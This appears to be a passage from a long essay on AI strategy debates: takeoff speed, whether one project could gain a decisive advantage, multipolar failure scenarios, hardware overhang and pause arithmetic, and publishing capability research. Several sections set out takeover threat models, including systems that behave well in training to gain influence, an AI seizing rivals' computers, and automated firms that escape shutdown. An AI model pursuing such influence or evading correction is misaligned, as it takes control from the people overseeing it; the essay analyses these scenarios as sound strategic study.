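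Self-interest and fashion are harder to rule out as causes of the retreat. Gradual takeoff was a convenient belief for anyone working at an AI company, because it implied that people could build powerful systems step by step and correct their mistakes. Christiano worked at one when he made the case, but he wrote down his premises, so anyone could examine them. Most of the opponents he was answering did not change their minds. In 2021 Yudkowsky still expected a sudden takeoff, and much of the apparent change in opinion came from new people who had learned about AI from neural networks rather than from the 2008 debate.

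Hanson made most of the case for gradual progress in 2008, ten years before Christiano did. By the time Christiano wrote, there was also a decade of evidence that neural networks improved as developers made them larger. That evidence was sound, but it all came from a period when people did the research, and Good's argument had always been about what happens once machines do it.

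## Whether one project would pull far ahead

People who expected a sudden takeoff usually expected a single winner as well. If one AI goes from human level to superintelligence in a week and its nearest rival is six months behind, it gets there long before the rival reaches human level. If the transition takes five years, the rival reaches human level when the leader is only a tenth of the way through. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, of the Future of Humanity Institute, thought a slow takeoff was more likely to leave many powerful actors, because developers would license out copies of their AI and competitors would have time to catch up. But the speed of takeoff does not settle whether one project would pull far ahead, and Kaj Sotala (2016) had already separated the two questions in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*.

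### One agent, one project or one country

Sotala quotes Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient for their holder to achieve "complete world domination". A project could have such an advantage and never use it. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not try to conquer the world. It is arguable whether it could have, since it had few bombs at first and the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe. It is hard to see what, short of a war, would have settled the question.

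If somebody did use such an advantage fully, the result would be a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control things like taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would count, and so would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that enough people followed and enforced. So a singleton could also arise by agreement, without anyone being able to conquer the rest. Bostrom thought a good singleton could end arms races, but a bad one would be worse than a bad state because no better-run neighbour could overtake it or take in its emigrants. He thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

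An AI, a project or a country can lead without the other two, although in the old picture an AI won together with the project that built it and that project's country. Suppose four companies in two countries have equally good AIs, and one of the AIs breaks into the other companies' computers and takes control of them. A single agent then dominates, although no company or country was ahead. Or suppose twenty governments pool their chips in a joint laboratory, which uses thousands of narrow programs, none able to act alone, to outperform everyone else. That project leads, but no agent or country does. Britain in the early nineteenth century was a leading country with no leading project, because its industrial advantage was spread over many competing firms.

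Each case needs a different safeguard. Alignment research might prevent the first disaster, but it would not stop governments from abusing a joint laboratory they control.

### What a six-month lead is worth

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff. He borrowed Christiano's idea of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and reasoned as follows:

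1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of 30 years has probably been enough to take over the world.
2. If progress goes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and a company could keep one for a few years by hoarding its discoveries.
4. So one project might come to dominate without any sudden jump.

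In January 2021 he withdrew the argument, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If one project is six months ahead of another and progress then becomes 60 times faster, how much the lead matters depends on where the extra speed comes from.

| Source of the speed-up | Gap, in progress at the old pace | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position |
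|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months |
| Each project's own private discoveries | 30 years | 6 months |
| Discoveries available to both at once | 6 months | 3 days |

In the middle row, the follower repeats everything the leader did, six months later. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating on a slip road. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. Similarly, the leader stays six months ahead, but the gap in progress grows from six months to thirty years at the ordinary pace. If his first premise is right, a gap that large is enough to take over the world.

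In the bottom row, a strong wind pushes both cars equally. Kokotajlo thought reality would be closer to this, and supposed that 90% of the leader's new ideas would come from public discoveries. At 60 times the old speed, both projects would then gain 54 years of public progress in a year. If the leader added six years of its own progress and the follower five, the gap would grow from six months to a year and a half of progress at the old speed, which the follower could cover in about nine days. To stay six months ahead, the leader would need a gap in ideas 60 times as large as before.

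Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely in this transition than in earlier ones. He guessed that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain one. He also doubted that the company would need to fight anyone, because it, or AIs that had taken it over, might gain control of a government through lobbying and some underhanded tactics.

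Evidence from 2026 suggests that a company's AI models can speed up both its own work and its rivals'. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the use of AI, and a company can use its own models privately before it sells them. But selling a model gives some of that advantage to rivals. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz judged that the model had learned partly from the output of Anthropic's Claude, a practice called distillation.

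### Catastrophes without a winner

Once people doubted that one project would pull far ahead, they needed another account of what powerful AI would look like and how it might go wrong. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that AI would develop as "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform some task, rather than as an agent. Translation is his example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe. Developing new services is itself a task, so AI could speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself. In this model, agents are one product among many, and general agents offer "no compelling value" that services do not. Drexler did not think this made the world safe, since good services could help people to build dangerous agents or do harm themselves.

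Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) still describes a catastrophe, but one without a sudden coup. In his scenario, society gets steadily better at achieving whatever it can measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. AI trained by trial and error widens this gap, until companies, police forces and legislatures pursue measurable goals by methods that no human understands well enough to correct. People may get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

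Christiano's other scenario ends abruptly. Training may produce systems that seek influence, because such systems would behave well in training to gain it. They make themselves useful until so much depends on them that society could not recover if they all failed together. Then a war or a cyberattack sets off one failure after another, and the systems no longer have a reason to cooperate. This scenario doesn't require a leading project, but it does require AI to be widely used first. Christiano wrote that with a fast enough takeoff, he would expect something more like the old picture, with the same problems arising inside one laboratory.

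Andrew Critch went further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), arguing that such a process can run at any speed. In his main story, companies buy software that does a manager's job, and those that refuse fall behind. Automated companies begin to trade mostly with one another, because human partners are too slow. They mine, build and manufacture everything they need, and sell people goods so cheap that no court can find any harm. By the time people realise that these companies do not serve them, nobody can shut them down, and the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen. Critch then retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of being left behind. The ending is the same, because competition pushes towards it regardless of who takes each step. He compares this to a group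 walking to a restaurant, which gets there even if the person in front changes or someone briefly wanders off.

Critch's story is weakest where the companies use up the oxygen people need. If a company's AI did what its shareholders wanted, it could compete as hard as the rest without suffocating them. The companies in the story have objectives that came out of training and that nobody can read, so the story includes failed alignment as well as competition. It does show that fixing one company's AI would not prevent the disaster, but competition alone may not be enough to kill everyone.

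The systems companies have built since then don't fit any of these accounts neatly. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* describes a model that can direct a team of smaller models working in parallel. This resembles Drexler's division of labour, but the workers are general-purpose agents. He expected such agents to have little to offer, yet companies compete to sell them. A team of agents also doesn't rule out a single dominant agent. A thousand copies of one model have the same training and probably the same flaws, and if they pursued the same goal, they might cooperate better than any group of people.

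### How close the developers are

The prediction that several developers would compete has held up better. Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many tests of AI models into one index, had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 in September 2026. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third overall with 61 on a later version of the index. Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* gives scores of 59 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol.

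Small differences on such an index mean little. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol within one point of Claude Fable 5. By September the firm had changed its tests, and the gap between the two models was three points. But no version of the index has shown one company far ahead of the others.

A lag in time is easier to interpret than a gap in points. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and counts the days since a closed model on public sale first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days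 behind at its release in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130, so Raschka's releases show no steady narrowing. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

Other measurements suggest that the lag has shrunk. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in the summer of 2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It is easy to repeat Kokotajlo's mistake here, because a lag in months is a poor measure of the gap in ability when the pace of progress is changing. Mowshowitz, who thought Kimi K3 was probably about six months behind, remarked that "the months are denser now". If the whole frontier had sped up as much as METR estimated for Anthropic, four to seven months would equal eight to fourteen months of progress at the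 old pace, and the gap in ability would have widened. If it had sped up only by the 17% that separates OpenAI's recent rate from Epoch's earlier trend, they would equal about five to eight months, and the gap would have narrowed.

All these comparisons use models that the public can buy or download. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, from more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about the safety of models they had not released. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, these models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI used another to help prove hundreds of results. Public rankings may therefore understate a lead. Since both companies have such models, this is better evidence that the two are far ahead of other companies than that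 one is far ahead of the other. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did, outsiders would know less about who was leading, and more of any speed-up would be private, as in the middle row of the table above.

### Leads between countries

Christiano never denied that a country could pull ahead. Kokotajlo was surprised to learn this, and his review quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power might get far enough ahead in technology to win a war easily, and in less and less time as progress accelerates. Christiano's objection was about smaller groups such as companies. So people could give up the idea of one dominant project and still believe that one nation could dominate.

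Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case at the level of countries in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, and expected automated researchers then to compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He argued that a lead of even a few months could then decide a war, and compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, when American forces with technology perhaps twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in days. He wanted American laboratories to guard their secrets far more closely, and expected the government to take over much of the work. He also thought a country with a two-year lead could spend some of that time making its AI safe, but would hardly dare to pause if its lead were only two months.

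In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a coalition of democracies that would secure its own supply of chips, keep advanced chips and the machines that make them from its adversaries, and use AI to gain military superiority. It would then offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it, until its opponents did better by joining than by holding out. This resembles the old plan for a pivotal act, with governments in place of a small team. If the plan worked completely, the coalition would be close to a singleton.

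The physicist Max Tegmark objected within weeks, in *The Hopium Wars*, that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so the coalition would be racing to build something that would defeat it too. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks and two co-authors argued that a state that saw a rival close to a decisive advantage would sabotage the rival's AI projects to avoid being dominated, by cyberattack or if necessary by bombing data centres. Tegmark's objection fails if alignment turns out to be easy, but the threat of sabotage would remain.

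America's lead is also short. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that in July 2026 officials in Washington feared losing it, and some wanted to put Chinese developers on trade blacklists. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, concluded from Kimi K3 that America could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation. The short lead could also support a different conclusion. If a rival can copy much of what a leader sells, the leader gains little dominance by moving faster, and an agreement between near-equals may be easier to reach than one between a winner and a loser.

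Kokotajlo now favours an agreement between the United States and China. According to Lawfare, his *AI 2040*, written with many co-authors, describes a scenario in which the two countries make their AI research highly transparent to each other so that neither feels it must race. In his old model, this would turn private discoveries into shared ones and shrink any lead to days. It would also help whichever country was behind, so the leader would agree only if it valued safety more than its advantage.

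### Who changed their minds

Kokotajlo's retraction is an unusually clear example of learning from an argument. He wrote down his premises, then identified the one that failed and explained why, without any new data. He had nothing obvious to gain from the retraction, and he recommended that LessWrong leave his original post out of its review of the best work of 2019. He and his critics could have seen the mistake from the start, but he says that none of the comments attacking that premise had found it.

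The wider shift away from expecting one project to pull far ahead is harder to date. Bostrom's definition gives no measurable level of advantage, and he predicted a singleton only "eventually", so neither claim could have been disproved by 2026. In 2008, Hanson already expected many firms to share the gains. The evidence came later, when several companies released similar models within months of one another.

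Most advocates of the national version were new, and some stood to gain. Aschenbrenner had started an investment firm focused on AGI. Amodei runs a company whose Chinese competitors would suffer from the chip controls he recommends. But Christiano had accepted the central premise of their case years earlier, with no such interest. Their case implies that a lead in chips should become a growing lead in AI, but by the AI Security Institute's count, the lead in months shrank between 2025 and the summer of 2026.

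Those who expect many competing actors could also be proved wrong. If they are right, the leading developers should stay close in ability as AI takes over more of the research. But if one company's models began to do most of its research, and the company published less, sold less and still widened its lead, then the 2014 picture of one project pulling far ahead would be right, except that it would have happened more slowly.

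## The hardware overhang: going faster now to avoid a jump later

Some people who thought gradual progress was safer than a sudden jump argued that developers should go faster now, because holding back would cause a jump later. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Sam Altman used this argument to justify OpenAI's pace. He wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff, partly because an early AGI would come with "less of a compute overhang". A year later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was trying to raise up to $7 trillion to build more chips. As the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, building more chips would increase the overhang that Altman had said he wanted to avoid.

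### Three meanings of "overhang"

A hardware overhang, or compute overhang, is existing computing power that nobody yet uses for the strongest AI. People have used the phrase in at least three ways, and going faster affects each kind of overhang differently.

In its oldest meaning, given in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, the term describes a world where the chips to run human-level AI exist before the software does. Suppose that when somebody works out how to build such an AI, the world already has enough chips to run a million copies. A million copies would soon be running. If the software came while chips were still scarce, the first AI would be expensive and would stay rare for a while. Bostrom discussed this kind of overhang in 2014 as a reason why takeoff might be fast. This was a forecast about AI, and it didn't imply that anyone should build AI sooner.

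Zach Stein-Perlman used "overhang" in a second sense in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), to mean the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by training them with more computing power. If a company could afford a training run a hundred times larger than the law allows, the overhang is a factor of a hundred.

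The third meaning is room for better algorithms. Even if every chip in the world is busy, the software may be wasteful. Chess gives an idea of how wasteful. In 1997 it took a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* found that the modern program Stockfish plays just as well on a personal computer from 1994, so personal computers were powerful enough to beat Kasparov three years before the match. If AI has similar room for improvement, the first human-level AI might find better algorithms and become far more capable without any new chips.

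| Meaning | What would reduce it | What building more chips does |
|---|---|---|
| Chips waiting for software | Reaching powerful AI while chips are scarce | Makes it larger |
| Training runs that could quickly grow | Training the largest models one can afford now | Makes it larger, unless developers use the new chips at once |
| Room for better algorithms | Finding the better algorithms now | Leaves the room as it is, but gives better algorithms more chips to run on |

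Altman's sentence makes most sense in the first meaning, because the earlier AGI arrives, the fewer chips there will be to run it. In the second meaning it could easily be false. If AGI had arrived in 2024, developers would still have been spending far less on training than they could afford, and could have followed the first AGI with a much larger one within a year or two. Someone who switches between the three meanings can use the argument to defend larger training runs, research on algorithms, or building AGI as soon as possible, but each of these reduces a different overhang and may increase the others.

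### The case for going faster

The argument goes like this:

1. When developers hold back, the things they could have used pile up. Chips get cheaper, researchers think of better methods, and investors keep their money.
2. When developers stop holding back, they can use all of this at once, and AI will jump.
3. A jump is more dangerous than the same progress spread over several years, because people get less time to study each level of ability before the next one arrives.
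4. So developers should use what they have as soon as they have it, even if powerful AI then comes sooner.

The first three steps are reasons not to stop and restart. The fourth also requires believing that time gained later is worth more than time lost now. Scott Alexander's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) explains why someone might believe this. An AI with the equivalent of a 200 IQ would be a far better subject for alignment research than a chatbot, and might even help with the research, while one with the equivalent of a 1,000 IQ might be impossible to control. Safety researchers would therefore like as long as possible between the two. If people have already found the easy improvements in algorithms by the time AI reaches 200, the only way to get to 1,000 is to buy enormous computers, which takes time and would be noticed by others.

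Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, estimated the size of this tradeoff in 2023 for language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models, but he worried that they were investing very little in agents. In a passage that former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo quotes in *What just happened?* (2026), Christiano called this neglect "dry tinder", because investment would rise rapidly as soon as agents looked profitable. He guessed that improving agents enough to speed AI up by one day now would slow it down by half a day later. He also guessed that a day with very powerful AI was worth about two ordinary days to people working on safety. On these figures, the half day gained later is worth as much as the day lost now, so speeding up brings no net gain or loss.

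He was sympathetic to any figure from 0 to 0.9 in place of the half day, which would make the later time worth between nothing and 1.8 present days. He therefore called himself ambivalent, though he leaned slightly in favour. He also said he would strongly discourage anyone from working on agents just to make AI safer by speeding it up.

Christiano similarly would rather that the first AI able to transform the world cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. A company that has spent $1 billion on a successful model can probably find $10 billion for the next one, but it will have more trouble going from $10 billion to $100 billion. He also thought the world would have been safer if people had trained GPT-4 in 2012, for $250 million, on a larger number of worse computers, because further progress would then have been expensive and easier to regulate.

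People who repeat the argument tend to leave out a condition on Christiano's figures. Speeding up *everything* by one day brings powerful AI one day closer, and none of that time is regained later. So if speeding up some kinds of progress regains time later, speeding up others must lose more time than it first appears to. Christiano put software and investment in AI research in the first group, and more or better chips firmly in the second. His version of the argument supports improving agents, and perhaps algorithms, while leaving chips scarce.

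### The arithmetic of a two-year halt

People have also used the overhang argument against proposals to pause AI. The size of the jump after a pause would depend mostly on what the pause stops. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.4 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability and estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. A developer with a constant budget would then have 1.4 × 6 = 8.4 times as much effective compute each year as the year before, counting better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

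Suppose governments stop all large training runs for two years, while chip makers and researchers carry on. The first run after the halt has about 70 times (8.4²) as much effective compute as the last one before it. If algorithm research stops too, only the chips improve, and the factor is about 2 (1.4²). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses older, lower estimates of 1.3 for hardware and 3 for algorithms.

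| What stops for two years | Next run, at 1.4 and 6 a year | Next run, at 1.3 and 3 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 71 times | 15 times |
| Large training runs and research on algorithms | 2.0 times | 1.7 times |

Unlike a halt, a ceiling on the size of training runs creates only a small overhang, because it holds back little progress. If developers can still train models as large as today's largest, their algorithms will improve each year, giving them a 36-fold gain while the ceiling is in force. When the ceiling ends, only the twofold gain from cheaper chips and any extra money developers are ready to spend can cause a jump.

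The same 70-fold growth would have happened without a halt, in two yearly steps of a factor of 8.4 each. Even if developers catch up completely after the halt, they only reach the level they would have reached by that date anyway, so the halt does harm only if the suddenness of the growth is itself harmful.

Ho and colleagues' scale of model capability gives a rough idea of how sudden the jump would be. The best models improved by 0.55 points a year, so two years of progress is 1.1 points. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a difference of 1.05. Full catch-up after a two-year halt would be about the same as going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with nothing in between. People would have had two more years to study GPT-4, but they would have missed the first reasoning models and everything learned from them. Whether they would be worse off depends on how much of the work needs new models and how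 much just needs time. One alignment researcher told Alexander that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was hardly anything to experiment on, but that researchers now had all the work they could handle with existing models.

Complete catch-up is also unlikely. As AI Impacts explains, a very large training run goes better if the company did one a tenth the size a year before. Developers also pay for larger models partly with income from smaller ones, and use existing models to speed up their research. A halt would interrupt all of this. It would also slow progress on algorithms, probably to less than sixfold a year, because researchers cannot tell whether some new algorithms work until they try them in a large model.

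Governments could spread out any remaining jump by raising the limit gradually. After two years of sixfold annual gains, a developer would need only one thirty-sixth as many operations to reproduce the best model from before the halt. Regulators could start by allowing training runs of that size. This approach fails if the halt ends abruptly, for example because a court strikes it down or because a rival country announces a breakthrough and the government panics.

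Better algorithms would make a halt harder to enforce, which is a worse problem than the jump at the end. At the higher rates of algorithmic progress, a model that cost $100 million to train before the halt would cost about $1.4 million after two years. Inspectors would have to watch far more computers to be sure that nobody was training one in secret. This is a good reason to include research on algorithms in any long halt, though research is much harder to monitor than data centres. Going faster now would only make the same models cheap even sooner.

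### Looking for overhangs in other technologies

If stored-up inputs usually cause jumps, the history of technology should contain some. Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). He found no good example of progress that followed a steady trend, paused because of an outside cause, and then quickly returned to the trend because some input had kept improving.

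The closest example of an overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Apart from one record in 1947, it did not really resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once somebody put one in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the old trend, and then progress paused again. But few people were trying to break the record, and they had little money. If the record had mattered more, someone would probably have built a jet car earlier, and progress would have been smoother.

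Progress in optical cables looks like an overhang on a graph, but it paused only because the next design needed three improvements to work together, where most earlier ones had needed a single change. Heninger also considered Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general kept improving. He could not find comparable prices from before and after, but Americans drank less afterwards than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. In the LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, people considered another possible case, the growth of the US Navy between the world wars. But no other great power's navy showed the same pattern, and the size of a navy depends more on foreign affairs than on technology.

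Heninger suggested several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then let them resume a year later under strict guidelines. The rules are still stricter than before the ban. A ban also drives away investors and students, who may not come back quickly. And it can slow hardware progress, since chip makers would have less reason to improve AI chips that nobody was allowed to use for large models.

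This evidence is weaker than several hundred graphs would suggest. Most technologies never had a pause imposed from outside while their main input kept improving, so most of the graphs could not have shown an overhang even if overhangs always followed such pauses. There seem to have been only a handful of relevant pauses. A reader of AI Impacts also objected that progress in many technologies depends on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas AI progress may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper. Still, people who were confident that a pause would cause a dangerous jump had no precedents, and Heninger concluded only that an overhang after an AI pause is plausible, but that nobody should treat it as the default.

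### Where the money went

The argument justifies going faster only if some resource stays scarce. In Altman's version that resource was chips, and AGI had to arrive before they became plentiful. According to Obsolete, even 1% of the $7 trillion he was reportedly seeking would have nearly doubled the world's yearly spending on chipmaking equipment. He did not raise $7 trillion, but in 2025 OpenAI signed computing deals worth up to about $1.5 trillion.

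Other companies did much the same. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The plans that Fortune reported in October 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion for 2026, about 80% more than in 2025. Some of the money came from people who worry about AI. Ngo says that Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner's investment firm, put $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production.

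The best defence of this building relies on the second meaning of overhang. If a company fills each new data centre with work as soon as it opens, no chips are idle. And if four companies already invest $740 billion a year, they cannot easily invest ten times as much, since $7.4 trillion is several per cent of world output. Christiano's reasoning about training costs implies that it is safer to reach powerful AI when spending is already near its limit. On this view, the boom has spent money that would otherwise have gone into AI all at once, at a more dangerous time.

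This point about money is reasonable, but the chips will still be there when the software improves. Training a model takes far more chips than running it. One reader of *Cruxes for overhang* estimated that GPT-4 was trained on about 10,000 GPUs and could run on about eight, so the same cluster could have run 1,250 copies when training finished. The same reader reckoned that a model three times larger would need nine times as many chips to train but only three times as many to run, so a cluster just large enough to train it could run 3,750 copies.

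An overhang of the first kind appears whenever a developer finishes training a powerful AI, even if everyone has used their chips promptly. Yudkowsky and Soares make this objection in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They add that even an AI that needed a large fraction of the world's chips might soon find algorithms that needed far fewer. As evidence that this is possible, they point out that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human being uses about as much as a large light bulb. The comparison shows that AI is nowhere near the physical limit on efficiency, but it is weak evidence about how soon anyone could find such algorithms.

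### When software is the bottleneck

Ngo complains more generally that people tended to choose whichever input they already wanted to speed up, then assume that something else would slow AI down later. One person would defend larger models, another better agents, and another more investment, each assuming the others would stay scarce. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limiting factor is always whatever no safety researcher has yet found a reason to accelerate. Christiano's condition that no time is regained later if everything speeds up leads to the same conclusion. A single researcher may be right that her project uses up an overhang, but if every researcher acts on similar reasoning, powerful AI just arrives sooner.

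Computing power was the resource most likely to stay scarce, because chip factories take years to build. But by 2026 many people in AI safety, including Christiano according to Ngo, took seriously the possibility of a software-only intelligence explosion, which a shortage of chips would not stop. Ngo argues that if one can happen, all the work people justified as reducing the hardware overhang was bringing it closer. He doesn't expect a software-only explosion himself, but he argues that people who do can no longer defend acceleration as a way to reduce the overhang.

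He is right about the version that Alexander described, in which researchers find the easy improvements early and further progress then depends on expensive computers. If AI could explode through software alone, there must be a great many improvements left to find, and finding some of them sooner mainly brings forward the day when AI can find the rest. The objection is weaker against Altman's original version. Even in a software-only explosion, the number of chips limits how many AI researchers can work at once and how many experiments they can run, so starting with fewer chips would probably make the explosion slower. A defender could therefore still say "sooner is safer", but only while also trying to keep the number of chips down, which hardly anyone in a position to speed AI up was doing.

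### Refuted, overtaken or only convenient

By 2026 the case for deliberately going faster seems to have had few public defenders. Ngo treats it as a past mistake, and Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as an excuse Altman made in 2023. The overhang argument has lasted better as an objection to pauses, and the arithmetic gives it some support. Anyone who proposes to halt large training runs while research on algorithms continues should still explain how the halt would end.

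Nobody refuted the argument with a decisive result, and doing so would have been hard. Altman did not say how large the overhang was, or how much it would have to shrink to make an earlier AGI worthwhile. Christiano gave figures, but nobody can observe how fast AI would have improved if agents had received less investment. Ngo calls the argument unfalsifiable in a sense, because its defenders can always imagine a worse alternative.

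The supply of chips changed most. The recommendation assumed that computing power would grow slowly, but companies then invested hundreds of billions of dollars a year to make it grow quickly. The main weakness, however, was visible from the beginning. Soares told Altman, in comments on a draft of his post, that releasing a series of weaker systems would do little to smooth out the changes he expected. Soon after the post appeared, Alexander wrote that if the aim was to let society adjust, a company should release a model and wait until people had adapted to it before releasing the next. Yet OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. He also thought the plan would work only if companies that were hurrying now behaved responsibly later, when the stakes and the profits would be higher.

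OpenAI did promise something of the kind. In the same post, it said that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI later asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches AI that can improve itself. The plan in 2023 was already to hurry early and slow down late, so this is less of a reversal than it looks, although the company has carried out the first part of that plan much more thoroughly than the second.

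Self-interest explains Altman's use of the argument better than it explains Christiano's. The argument supported what a company that sells AI would have wanted to do anyway. It also implied that chips should stay scarce, which was inconvenient for such a company, and Altman sought to increase the supply. Ngo heard him make the case in person in 2022 or 2023. When Ngo later learned of the plans for chip factories, he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman may instead have believed the argument without ever letting it affect a decision, or changed his mind without saying so. Christiano no longer worked for a company that gained from going faster, and he acknowledged points that counted against his argument. He was not quite neutral, though, because he made his point about training costs while defending his earlier work at OpenAI on training models with human feedback,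 which critics blamed for helping to make ChatGPT a success.

People could test one prediction of the argument without a worldwide pause. If progress depends mainly on computing power and published research, a company that stops its large training runs for a year while others continue should be able to catch up almost at once when it resumes. If progress depends more on experience, the company should stay about a year behind.

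## Publishing research that could speed up AI

How quickly a company could catch up after a pause depends partly on what its rivals publish in the meantime. Alignment researchers publish too, and some of their methods make AI more capable. OpenAI, MIRI and Anthropic have each decided to keep important work private, partly because they feared it would help others build AI faster or less carefully. But OpenAI and Anthropic also have products to protect, and a company would usually withhold the same research whether it was worried about safety or about competitors.

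### Doing the work, publishing it and releasing the model

People arguing about openness often treat three decisions as one. A researcher decides whether to do work that could make AI more capable, and then whether to tell others how she did it. If the work produced a model, her employer decides whether to let others use it, and in what form. A company that sells access to a model on its own computers can cut off a customer who misuses it, but it cannot take back weights that people have downloaded.

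| Work already done | Did the developer publish the method? | Did it release the model? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Yes, in a paper | Only a much smaller version |
| Claude, 2022 | Partly, in papers on training AI assistants | Not until after ChatGPT |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Hardly at all | Yes, as a paid service |
| MIRI's research from 2018 | No | There was no model |

A developer can be cautious about releasing a model but not about publishing its methods, or the other way round. OpenAI kept the full GPT-2 from the public but described how it worked, and in August 2019 two young computer scientists from Brown University released a copy of about the same size, using roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-4. It let anyone pay to use the model but didn't explain how to build it, so competitors had to work that out themselves.

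### The usual rule

Alignment researchers often say that researchers should publish work if it helps safety more than it helps capabilities. This can mean two different things. Suppose powerful AI arrives once the world has done a certain amount of capabilities research, and is safe only if the world has done enough alignment research by then. A paper adds *s* units of alignment research and *c* units of capabilities research. The rest of the world then does *c* fewer units of capabilities research before AI arrives, and the world loses the alignment research it would have done alongside them. If others do *r* units of alignment research for each unit of capabilities research, that loss is *rc*, so the paper helps if *s* is greater than *rc*.

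Suppose others do one unit of alignment research for every twenty of capabilities research, and a paper adds one unit of alignment and ten of capabilities. Others would have done half a unit of alignment alongside those ten units of capabilities, so the paper's net gain for alignment is half a unit. By this reasoning it should be published, even though it contributes ten times as much to capabilities. Someone who applies the rule literally, and asks whether the alignment contribution *s* is greater than the capabilities contribution *c*, would keep it private.

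Both versions assume that people can tell the two kinds of research apart, which is often difficult. They also assume that the balance between the two is what matters. But a hundred easy results may not make up for one hard result that nobody has found. People who hope governments will act also want more time, which they lose if AI comes sooner.

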